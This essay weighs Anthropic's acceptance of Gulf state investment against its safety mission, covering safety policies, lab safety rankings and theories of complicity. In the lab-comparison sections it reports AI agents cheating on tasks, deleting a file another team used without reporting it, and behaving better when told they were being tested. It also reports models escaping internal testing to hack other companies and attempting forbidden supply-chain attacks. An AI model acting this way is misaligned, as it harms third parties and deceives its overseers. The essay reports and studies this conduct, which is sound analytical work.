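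Anthropic could also have sought money from other investors first. A lab can turn down Gulf money and change its mind a few months later, but it cannot easily get back shares it has sold to a government. Amodei had some reason in July 2025 to think Anthropic needed Gulf money, and much less reason by the end of September. The case for early money might excuse Qatar's first investment, but it does little to justify including Gulf funds in the far larger rounds of 2026, when other investors were competing to get in.

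### OpenAI's greater need

OpenAI has a stronger case for needing the money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, summarises OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Gulf News reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had reached a record of about $10 billion, but its operating loss had widened.

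A company with losses like these has to keep raising money or cut spending severely. Anthropic, by comparison, had an operating loss of about four cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026.

Even so, Gulf funds have supplied a modest part of OpenAI's capital. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company by Varghese's count. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had already promised $110 billion of that, which left at most $12 billion for MGX and everyone else. Some of Amazon's money depended on later conditions, so a fund that paid at once may have been worth more to OpenAI than its share of the round suggests.

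OpenAI's need for cash makes the first premise more believable. That need also gives the Gulf investors OpenAI is courting for its next round the leverage that Amodei wanted to deny them.

### Giving up Chinese customers

Anthropic has refused money before. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, later put the figure at several hundred million.

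If the true figure was $300 million, it was about 6.5 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a real sacrifice for a company that expected years of losses. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning that much in under two days.

The comparison with Gulf capital is imperfect. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the net loss may have been smaller, because a lab that is short of computing power can use the freed chips to serve other customers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the rule, since it accuses Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers. Giving up some customers also differs from giving up an investor, who supplies money before there are any sales.

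### The dispute with the Pentagon

The other refusal had much higher stakes. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence work. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, however, a Washington appeals court let the label stand in a split decision, and the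 company is now seeking a new hearing before all of that court's judges.

The contract was small, and the larger danger was that other customers would leave. In a court filing in March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, warned that the government's actions could reduce the year's revenue by billions of dollars. The company also warned investors in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

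Yet revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The February round came shortly before Trump's order, but in May, with the dispute unresolved, investors put in another $65 billion at two and a half times the earlier valuation. So a safety-focused lab refused a demand from the US government, was officially punished for it, and still raised more money than ever.

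The refusal may still have cost Anthropic revenue. Businesses were rushing to buy AI for writing software, and the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. The refusal also brought publicity that quietly turning down a sovereign fund would not, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days of Trump's order.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but its fight with the Pentagon is only one possible cause. Mowshowitz gives more weight to users' dislike of several Anthropic models and OpenAI's release of an impressive one. A lab with OpenAI's losses can't assume it would get through a similar fight as easily, because Anthropic had tens of billions of dollars in reserve and more demand than its chips could serve.

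## Does a cautious lab at the frontier make AI safer?

The second premise is that the lab's presence at the frontier makes AI safer. The size of V, the good the lab does there, depends on this premise. V could be negative if the lab's main effect is to make its rivals hurry.

A cautious lab might set an example that rivals copy, do safety research that needs the most capable models, or influence the law. It might also hold a place in the market that a less cautious company would otherwise take.

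### Safety frameworks, from company policy to law

The best evidence that rivals copy a cautious lab is the spread of safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defining AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

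OpenAI published a framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. They included Meta, xAI and Abu Dhabi's G42.

GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and New York's will do the same from January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

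Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. The idea came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time. The British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI might have adopted a framework that winter anyway. But a nonprofit's proposal is easier to dismiss as impractical before any company has tried it.

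Anthropic already had this influence when it was a small company trailing OpenAI, before any Gulf fund had invested in it directly. It had to be a credible developer for others to take notice, but it did not need a hundred billion dollars.

### How far Anthropic has loosened its own rules

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, 2026, in Version 3.0 of its safety policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the new policy's argument that one developer pausing while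 less careful ones carried on "could result in a world that is less safe".

The new policy still allows a pause, but only if Anthropic's leadership judges that certain conditions hold. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written the conditions into the original if it had always intended them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and asks why any other lab should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

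Other labs had been loosening their rules too. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement ready.

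Anthropic dropped the pause because it feared falling behind less careful rivals, which is much the same reason it had for seeking Gulf money. But a lab that gives up a safeguard whenever it becomes a competitive disadvantage will end up resembling those rivals, and its place at the frontier will then be worth less. V therefore depends partly on what the lab chooses to give up.

Anthropic has also added some obligations. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced regular risk reports, a procedure for outside review of them, and a public list of safety goals. The company met one of those goals in October 2026, almost three months early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was to develop an in-house method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards, one that would match everything outside participants in its reward programme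 had found.

Later revisions are harder to classify. Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for two of the gravest dangers, automated AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. These revisions may reflect better knowledge of the risks, but they also make it difficult for an outsider to know what rules will bind the company in six months.

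In November Anthropic appeared to tighten its safety measures. Just before the share sale, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is real restraint from a newly public company with shareholders to please. But a pause on general release does not by itself stop a lab from training stronger models or using them in its own research, and it is too early to know whether any rival will follow.

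### Safety research that needs frontier models

Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), for example, describes research Anthropic published in August 2026 on models that learned to cheat during training and later misbehaved in more serious ways. Outsiders would struggle to do this work on the newest models, because labs rarely give anyone else access to their training process.

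Independent researchers can still do a good deal of other work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation, but it did not need to build a frontier model. If laws gave independent researchers that kind of access to every lab, AI safety would depend less on having a cautious company at the frontier.

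Safety research can also speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to make systems follow human intentions. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which started the commercial race.

People disagree about how much the research has achieved. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and described its "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen conversations for forbidden material, as a constructive attempt to prevent catastrophe. But they judged such efforts across the industry "entirely inadequate".

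### Influence on lawmakers

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the governor signed it, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund on the other side, which set out to discourage regulation and started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October 2026 the fund had reported a quarter with no new donations, and groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

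This route probably gives a rich, cautious lab its clearest advantage over a poor one, since it can pay for campaigns and legislators can't easily accuse it of ignorance, though they can accuse it of self-interest. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asks what the two companies stand to gain by warning of danger while trying to shape the rules. They might gain laws modelled on documents they wrote themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that these documents sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A law that only requires a company to publish such a document doesn't fix those gaps, although Illinois's audit requirement addresses one of them.

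### How the labs compare

The remaining argument is that if Anthropic left the frontier, a worse company would take its customers, staff and chips. The strength of this argument depends on how much worse the other companies are.

For the July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas, and OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. These reviewers may grade the whole industry harshly, but that would not obviously favour one American lab over another.

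In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how the models behave. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios. In one, described by Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

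| Lab | Overall safety grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

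Anthropic leads OpenAI by about a third of a letter grade overall, and the gap between either of them and xAI is far larger. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same poor mark in existential safety, which here means a company's preparation for AI that could escape human control. This is the area that matters most to Anthropic's mission.

So the value of Anthropic's presence at the frontier depends on which labs would take over its users. Suppose the company closed and everyone using Fable 5.2 switched to GPT-6.2 Astra. By Gray Swan's measure, cheating would fall from 4.1 percent of tasks to 0.8 percent. But if one user in fifteen went to Grok 4.7 instead, the average would return to about 4.1 percent, and if more did, Anthropic's closure would make cheating more common.

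The scores are too uncertain to support fine distinctions between models. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. He also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Scores also differ widely between models from the same company, as with Google's two.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. This was a quick, tentative experiment on one task, but it is a reason to doubt that 4.1 percent describes how Fable behaves at work.

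Both leading labs have had serious failures outside such benchmarks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. OpenAI's case was worse, with about 1,200 agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, attributes Anthropic's milder record partly to luck.

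### The best score went to the lab with deeper Gulf ties

OpenAI did better than Anthropic on Gray Swan's cheating test, although OpenAI has deeper supply ties to the Gulf. This result doesn't show that the supply deals are harmless. The test measures whether an agent does its task honestly, which an official compiling a list of dissidents would also want. The harm from a supply deal comes from what the customer asks the agent to do, and the test doesn't cover that.

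The result weakens one argument for Anthropic in particular. If OpenAI's models behave about as well as Anthropic's, Anthropic's presence adds less than its supporters suppose, at least where OpenAI would be the replacement. OpenAI can also defend itself more credibly in the same way, since a lab whose models behave well can say that its survival makes AI safer. Anthropic cannot easily use that argument to justify its own dealings and deny it to a competitor with the better score.

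### The charge that cautious labs speed the race

Critics argue that even a careful lab does harm by being a strong competitor. When it releases a better model, rivals see what is possible and what customers will pay for, and they have less time to test their own models. In 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of Claude, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the race began anyway. Anthropic has since become one of the fastest developers. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that, in most respects, it will not slow down alone.

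Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon was leaving the industry, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

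There had been similar resignations before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time, important staff still at Anthropic endorsed the warning. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then, as paddo notes, published a plan to keep building.

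Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October and asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) grants that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, and he rejects each company's claim that only it would deploy powerful AI morally. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Amodei had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that Bengio found very similar to his own. He complained that they had often spoken about the danger but done too little about it.

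Bengio has a stake in this debate because he is recruiting for LawZero, his nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. LawZero also tests his argument. If it can make important safety advances without competing to sell the strongest model, then much of the good attributed to a cautious frontier lab can be done without such a lab.

However, if only the worried employees resign, the company may carry on at nearly the same speed with fewer people inside who object. For Bengio's appeal to work, enough employees would have to leave to slow the labs down or make governments take notice.

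Amodei gave his fullest answer to such critics in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so the probability of disaster is not fixed. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters enormously how each of them does so. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all labs are equally dangerous, but it does not answer Coxon's complaint that competition makes the careful labs less careful. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, agrees with Coxon that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

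Both sides could be partly right, because the benefits and harms grow at different rates as a lab gets bigger. Anthropic helped to spread safety frameworks when it was small, but a lab puts far more pressure on its rivals when it is large and close to the lead. In November the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first for safety in July, condemned it for racing recklessly towards AI that improves itself. Both judgments can be right, since the safest company in a race can also help set the pace. If the harms now grow faster than the benefits, extra billions from a Gulf fund may speed up AI more than they make it safer, even if the lab's existence has been good for the world overall.

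### Why the premise is hard to test

Nobody can observe how the last five years would have gone if Anthropic had not existed. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or they might have lost every argument there. Google might have released chatbots later, or xAI might have more customers. Anthropic's rise also coincided with ChatGPT, a surge of government interest and a great deal of work by nonprofits, so any of these could have caused a change in how labs behaved after 2021.

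Internal documents would help show whether a cautious lab at the frontier makes AI safer. An OpenAI memo recommending a safety test because Anthropic had adopted it would be good evidence that it does, while a memo ordering a test cut short because a new Claude model was about to be released would be good evidence against this. Such records may emerge from lawsuits or auditors. For now, the people who know most are employees whose work and wealth depend on the answer. Bengio, who had less money at stake than they do, admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

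This uncertainty changes the calculation for a deal. In the earlier example, a gain of two percentage points in the lab's chance of staying at the frontier justified costs of 15 units when V was 1,000. If V could instead be −1,000, because the lab speeds the race, the lab should accept the same deal only if it is at least 87.5 percent sure that its presence does good.

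## What makes a supplier complicit in a government's wrongs?

The formula for weighing a deal includes H, the harm that the deal assists, but it does not define assisting. If police officers use a lab's model to identify an anonymous critic and then arrest her, the lab has plainly helped them. The lab's role is less clear if the officers could have found her without the model, if nobody at the lab knew who was using it, or if the lab accepted investment from the government but sold it nothing.

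Philosophers disagree about when a supplier is complicit because they disagree about what complicity is. *Complicity* (Kutz 2000) argues that people become complicit by intentionally joining in what a group does. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) requires a causal contribution to someone else's wrong. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree that depends on several factors.

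### Joining a shared project

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of one of Kutz's talks, says he argues against the common assumption that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it. On that assumption, every member of a large enough group can truthfully deny responsibility. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many crews took part that no single airman changed the outcome.

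Kutz replaces that assumption with his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, people are accountable for a wrong that others do if they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". They are tied to the wrong by a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does. For example, if one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each is doing part of something they do together.

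Two of Kutz's cases involve jobs much like those at an AI lab. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer goods. He may have doubts about the mines, but he keeps working with the company, and Kutz holds him accountable. In the other, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

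Kutz thinks Miriam cannot sustain her excuse psychologically. Pauer-Studer doubts that this reply applies to everyone it should, because some people sustain such excuses for a whole career. She would ask instead whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the institution's rules and aims. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who could not coherently describe himself as an upright judge while serving the SS. By the same test, a lab could not coherently call itself a neutral toolmaker while tuning a system for a secret police force.

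Kutz's principle fits a lab that works closely with a ministry for years. It fits less well when a lab sells a standard product to a stranger, since a shopkeeper who sells a hammer has not joined in whatever the customer builds with it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to more suppliers by covering people who participate knowingly, whether or not they intend the collective wrong.

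### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner thinks nobody can be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. Unlike a principal, an accomplice contributes through what someone else does. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death, but the hitman does the killing. Similarly, a company that supplies a torturer does not itself torture anyone, but it may help bring about the torture.

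The help has to work. If a burglar breaks in with borrowed tools, the lender has contributed, even if the burglar could have managed without them. If the burglar leaves the tools in the van, the lender has only tried to help. That may still be wrong, but Gardner would not call it complicity. (Whether the lender can excuse himself by pointing to other people with tools to lend is a separate question.)

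Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied to Gardner with the case of Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men at a party planning to rob a liquor store and decided, unasked, to keep watch outside. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over and convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz imagines that Larkin came in time but another lookout shouted first. Larkin would then have made no difference to the burglary, but Kutz thinks he would still have been an accomplice because he meant to help and his help could have mattered.

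Kutz had in mind a more serious case, in which US government lawyers wrote memoranda from 2002 onward arguing that laws against torture and prisoner abuse did not bind American interrogators in the way most people thought. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memoranda, but Kutz argues that the lawyers were complicit anyway, because they gave encouragement and legal cover that could have made a difference.

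For a lab, the dispute matters most when its help isn't needed. Suppose a lab provides a security service with a backup system for tracking dissidents, and the service never needs it. Gardner would say that the lab attempted something wrong but was not complicit in the arrests, while Kutz would say that it was complicit. Now suppose a security service buys ordinary office software and uses it to plan an arrest. Gardner could call the seller complicit because the software contributed causally, though he leaves open what the seller must have known or intended. On Kutz's original principle, the seller probably did not participate in the arrest.

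### A matter of degree

Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin is a philosopher. According to Hugo Slim's 2013 review, their book starts with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

Lepora and Goodin separate contributors from joint wrongdoers, whom they call co-principals. A joint wrongdoer's acts are part of the wrong itself. The lookout and the getaway driver are as much bank robbers as the people holding the guns. A contributor helps from outside, like a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin accuse Kutz of blurring the two by treating everyone who contributes as a participant.

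Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* uses technology to illustrate the distinction between contributing to a wrong and committing it jointly. A researcher who develops a better face-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm others later do with it. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers. The difference lies in what the consultants agreed to do, since their code may be no better or worse than the researcher's.

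Merely associating with a wrongdoer is not complicity unless it encourages the wrong. A lab's chief executive does not become complicit in a government's arrests just by posing for photographs with its crown prince. But if the prestige of the visit emboldens the government, posing for those photographs contributes to the wrong.

Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity:

- The contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
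- The contributor knows, or could and should have known, that it contributes.
- The contributor knows, or could and should have known, that the other party's act is wrong.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, a contributor can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. This departs sharply from Kutz's view. Criminal law is also divided on this point, since knowledge is enough to make someone an accomplice in Britain, while most American courts require purpose. But a supplier who meets Lepora and Goodin's threshold for complicity has only what they call "a case to answer", and may have a good answer.

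How much blame the supplier bears, before anyone counts the good that the deal might do, depends on a formula:

Blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Badness (BF) | How bad the principal's wrong is |
| Responsibility (RF) | Whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew of the contribution and knew that the principal's act was wrong |
| Contribution (CF) | How central the contribution was, how close to the wrong, how reversible, when it came, whether the contributor helped make the plan, and how readily the contributor went along with it |
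| Shared purpose (SP) | How far the contributor's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly the contributor holds them and how far they guide what the contributor does |

How central a contribution is depends partly on whether it was essential. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution if the murder could not realistically have happened otherwise. A backup assassin's contribution is potentially essential, because the first assassin might have missed. So Lepora and Goodin would agree with Kutz about the security service's unused backup system, but would give it less weight than a system in daily use.

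Because the formula multiplies factors, a single zero can remove all blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but she does not act voluntarily, so her RF is zero and so is her blame. A supplier that shares none of the wrongdoer's aims can still be blamed under the first half of the formula.

BF measures how serious a wrong is, not how guilty the person who commits it is. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Although Jim does the worse thing, Sam is more to blame. By the same reasoning, a company that freely sells a surveillance system may be more to blame than a frightened junior officer who runs the searches.

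Oddly, BF does not appear in the second half of the formula. Read literally, the formula gives a supplier that shares a government's purpose the same extra blame whether that purpose is to fine jaywalkers or kill opponents. SP makes sense only if it has higher values for worse purposes.

### Benefiting from stolen wealth

A lab that only sells shares to a sovereign fund is likely to contribute little to any abuse, but it can still be criticised for benefiting from an injustice. Gardner distinguishes this kind of wrong from ordinary complicity. If a country builds its roads with slave labour, foreign companies that profit from the cheap roads arguably do something wrong, even though they enslaved nobody. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, similarly distinguishes being responsible for the outcome of another's wrong from being tainted by it.

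*Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (Wenar, 2008) makes the best-known argument that authoritarian oil money is tainted. It starts from the principle, found in the main human rights treaties, that a country's natural resources belong to its people. A thief who sells a stolen watch cannot pass on ownership of it, however much the buyer pays. The same is true of a ruler who sells the people's oil without their authority, so companies that buy it are trading in stolen goods.

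Wenar argues that a ruler can treat the people's silence as consent to the sales only if the people can find out about the sales, can stop them without severe consequences and are not under extreme manipulation by the seller. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Obiang jailed opponents and controlled the media, people could not safely object to the oil sales or even learn their terms.

Wenar wanted a test that American courts could apply, so he proposed using Freedom House's ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). A 7 for either political rights or civil liberties would show that valid consent was impossible. He calculated that, by this standard, more than 600 million barrels of stolen oil entered the United States each year, about an eighth of its oil imports.

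In recent editions, Freedom House has given Saudi Arabia and the UAE a 7 for political rights and Qatar a 6, so Saudi and Emirati oil would fail Wenar's test and Qatari gas would pass. Wenar deliberately set the bar low to catch only the cases that nobody could reasonably dispute, and passing does not prove that anyone consented. The wealth of many Emirati citizens does not change the UAE's result, because people can benefit from the sale of their property without having permitted it.

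Wenar was writing about companies that buy resources, so applying his argument to a lab that sells shares takes a further step. The lab receives money, some of which may come from oil and some from earlier investments or outside investors. Courts treat stolen money more leniently than stolen watches. Someone who accepts money in good faith, in exchange for something of equal value, can usually keep it even if the payer stole it. A lab would have difficulty claiming good faith, since it can look up the same ratings as everyone else.

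The lab, however, gives the country an asset in exchange for its money. If Emiratis one day gain control of their government, its funds will hold Anthropic shares, whereas the oil that Exxon bought will have been burned. That makes the case against selling shares weaker than Wenar's case against buying oil. But Wenar also worries that foreign money helps rulers pay for police, buy off rivals and do without taxes, and the returns from a profitable investment can do the same.

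New Rambler Review's *What Our Dollars Fuel*, which discusses Wenar's later book, notes that economists dispute whether resource wealth makes countries more authoritarian on average. The answer affects estimates of how much harm the money does, but not the claim about ownership, because spending stolen money on hospitals does not make it any less stolen.

A lab cannot answer this complaint with a strict usage policy, because the complaint is not about how anyone uses its models. It could decline the money or give up what it gained. Wenar proposed that if China bought oil from Sudan's regime, the United States should tax Chinese imports and hold an equal sum in trust for the Sudanese people until they had a minimally decent government. A lab could set up a similar trust on a small scale, but it would first have to work out what it had gained. For Anthropic in 2026, that was probably little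 more than a better share price.

### Four deals compared

The table applies Lepora and Goodin's formula to four deals with an authoritarian state. BF runs from 0 to 100, and RF and CF from 0 to 1. SP is zero throughout, assuming the lab does not want anyone persecuted. The numbers are invented, and each score applies only if the wrong in the second column happens.

| Deal | Wrong the deal might assist | RF | BF | CF | Score |
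|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sovereign fund's minority stake | Jailing critics | 0.9 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot subscriptions for the public | Officials writing propaganda | 0.5 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| A permit system for a ministry | Refusing permits to critics' families | 0.6 | 30 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| A data-analysis system for a security service | Jailing critics | 0.9 | 80 | 0.5 | 36 |

The stake and the security system involve the same terrible wrong, and the lab knows in both cases whom it is dealing with. Their scores differ only because the lab contributes less to the wrong through the stake. A fund's profit passes through a treasury and several political decisions before it pays for a prison cell, and a Gulf state would have the money for one anyway. Gardner would want evidence that the profit helped at all. On Kutz's view, the stake makes the fund a participant in the lab's project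 without making the lab a participant in the state's. The strongest complaint against the stake is therefore the benefit-based one, and a critic who accepts it may reject the deal however small the lab's contribution is.

In the case of the chatbot, complicity depends on what the lab knows. A lab with millions of subscribers in a country knows that some of them will misuse its product, but not which ones. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), which concerns civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, argues that developers must address the uses they can reasonably foresee. So a lab that avoids finding out how its product is used is still responsible for addressing misuse it could reasonably have foreseen.

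Suppose the lab's monitoring then shows that someone in a ministry is using an ordinary account to compile a list of bloggers to arrest. The lab now knows about a much worse wrong and a much closer contribution. If it does nothing, RF might rise to 0.9, BF to 80 and CF to 0.3, raising the score from 0.4 to 21.6. Gardner accepts that failing to prevent a wrong can amount to complicity, although other people are often better placed to step in. The lab is very well placed here because, unlike the seller of a hammer, it can see what the customer is doing and take the product back. Kutz's original principle is harder to apply, since the lab never meant to take part in anything with this user. Lawson's wider version would cover the case once the lab knew.

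The lab's complicity in the permit system depends on whether the ministry does anything wrong. If the ministry checks food imports fairly, as OpenAI's pilot project in Abu Dhabi is meant to do, BF is zero and the lab is not complicit. If it uses the system to ruin the businesses of dissidents' relatives, the lab has helped to run the process that ruined them. Leaving the final decision to officials makes the lab's contribution somewhat less direct. A lab deciding beforehand should also multiply the score by the probability of abuse. If it puts that probability at one in ten, the expected score falls from 5.4 to 0.54.

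Kutz's theory gives no clear answer about permits, because the answer depends on how one describes the project the lab has joined. The lab can accurately be described as helping to inspect imported food, which is useful, or as helping to run an unelected government, which is much more doubtful. Gardner avoids this problem by asking only whether the system contributed to a particular unjust refusal.

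The security system scores high on every factor. The lab knows the customer, the wrong is grave, and the product helps find people to arrest. The theories agree about this deal if the service uses the system against critics. If the lab's engineers also help decide what identifies someone as a dissident, they have joined in planning the persecution. That makes them joint wrongdoers, so the formula for mere contributors no longer applies.

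A security service may also use the same system to stop a bombing. The formula leaves out that good because it measures only blame for the wrong. A lab can argue that the good outweighs the blame, but the arrests of critics would still count against the lab.

### Is the scoring falsely precise?

One objection is that the numbers are made up. Nobody can measure whether a contribution is 0.3 or 0.2, and calling one injustice exactly twice as bad as another may be meaningless. A lab that wants to sign a deal can also lower each factor slightly until the score looks harmless. Slim, who admired the book, noticed its "penchant for formulas" and found the resulting framework "a bit clunky".

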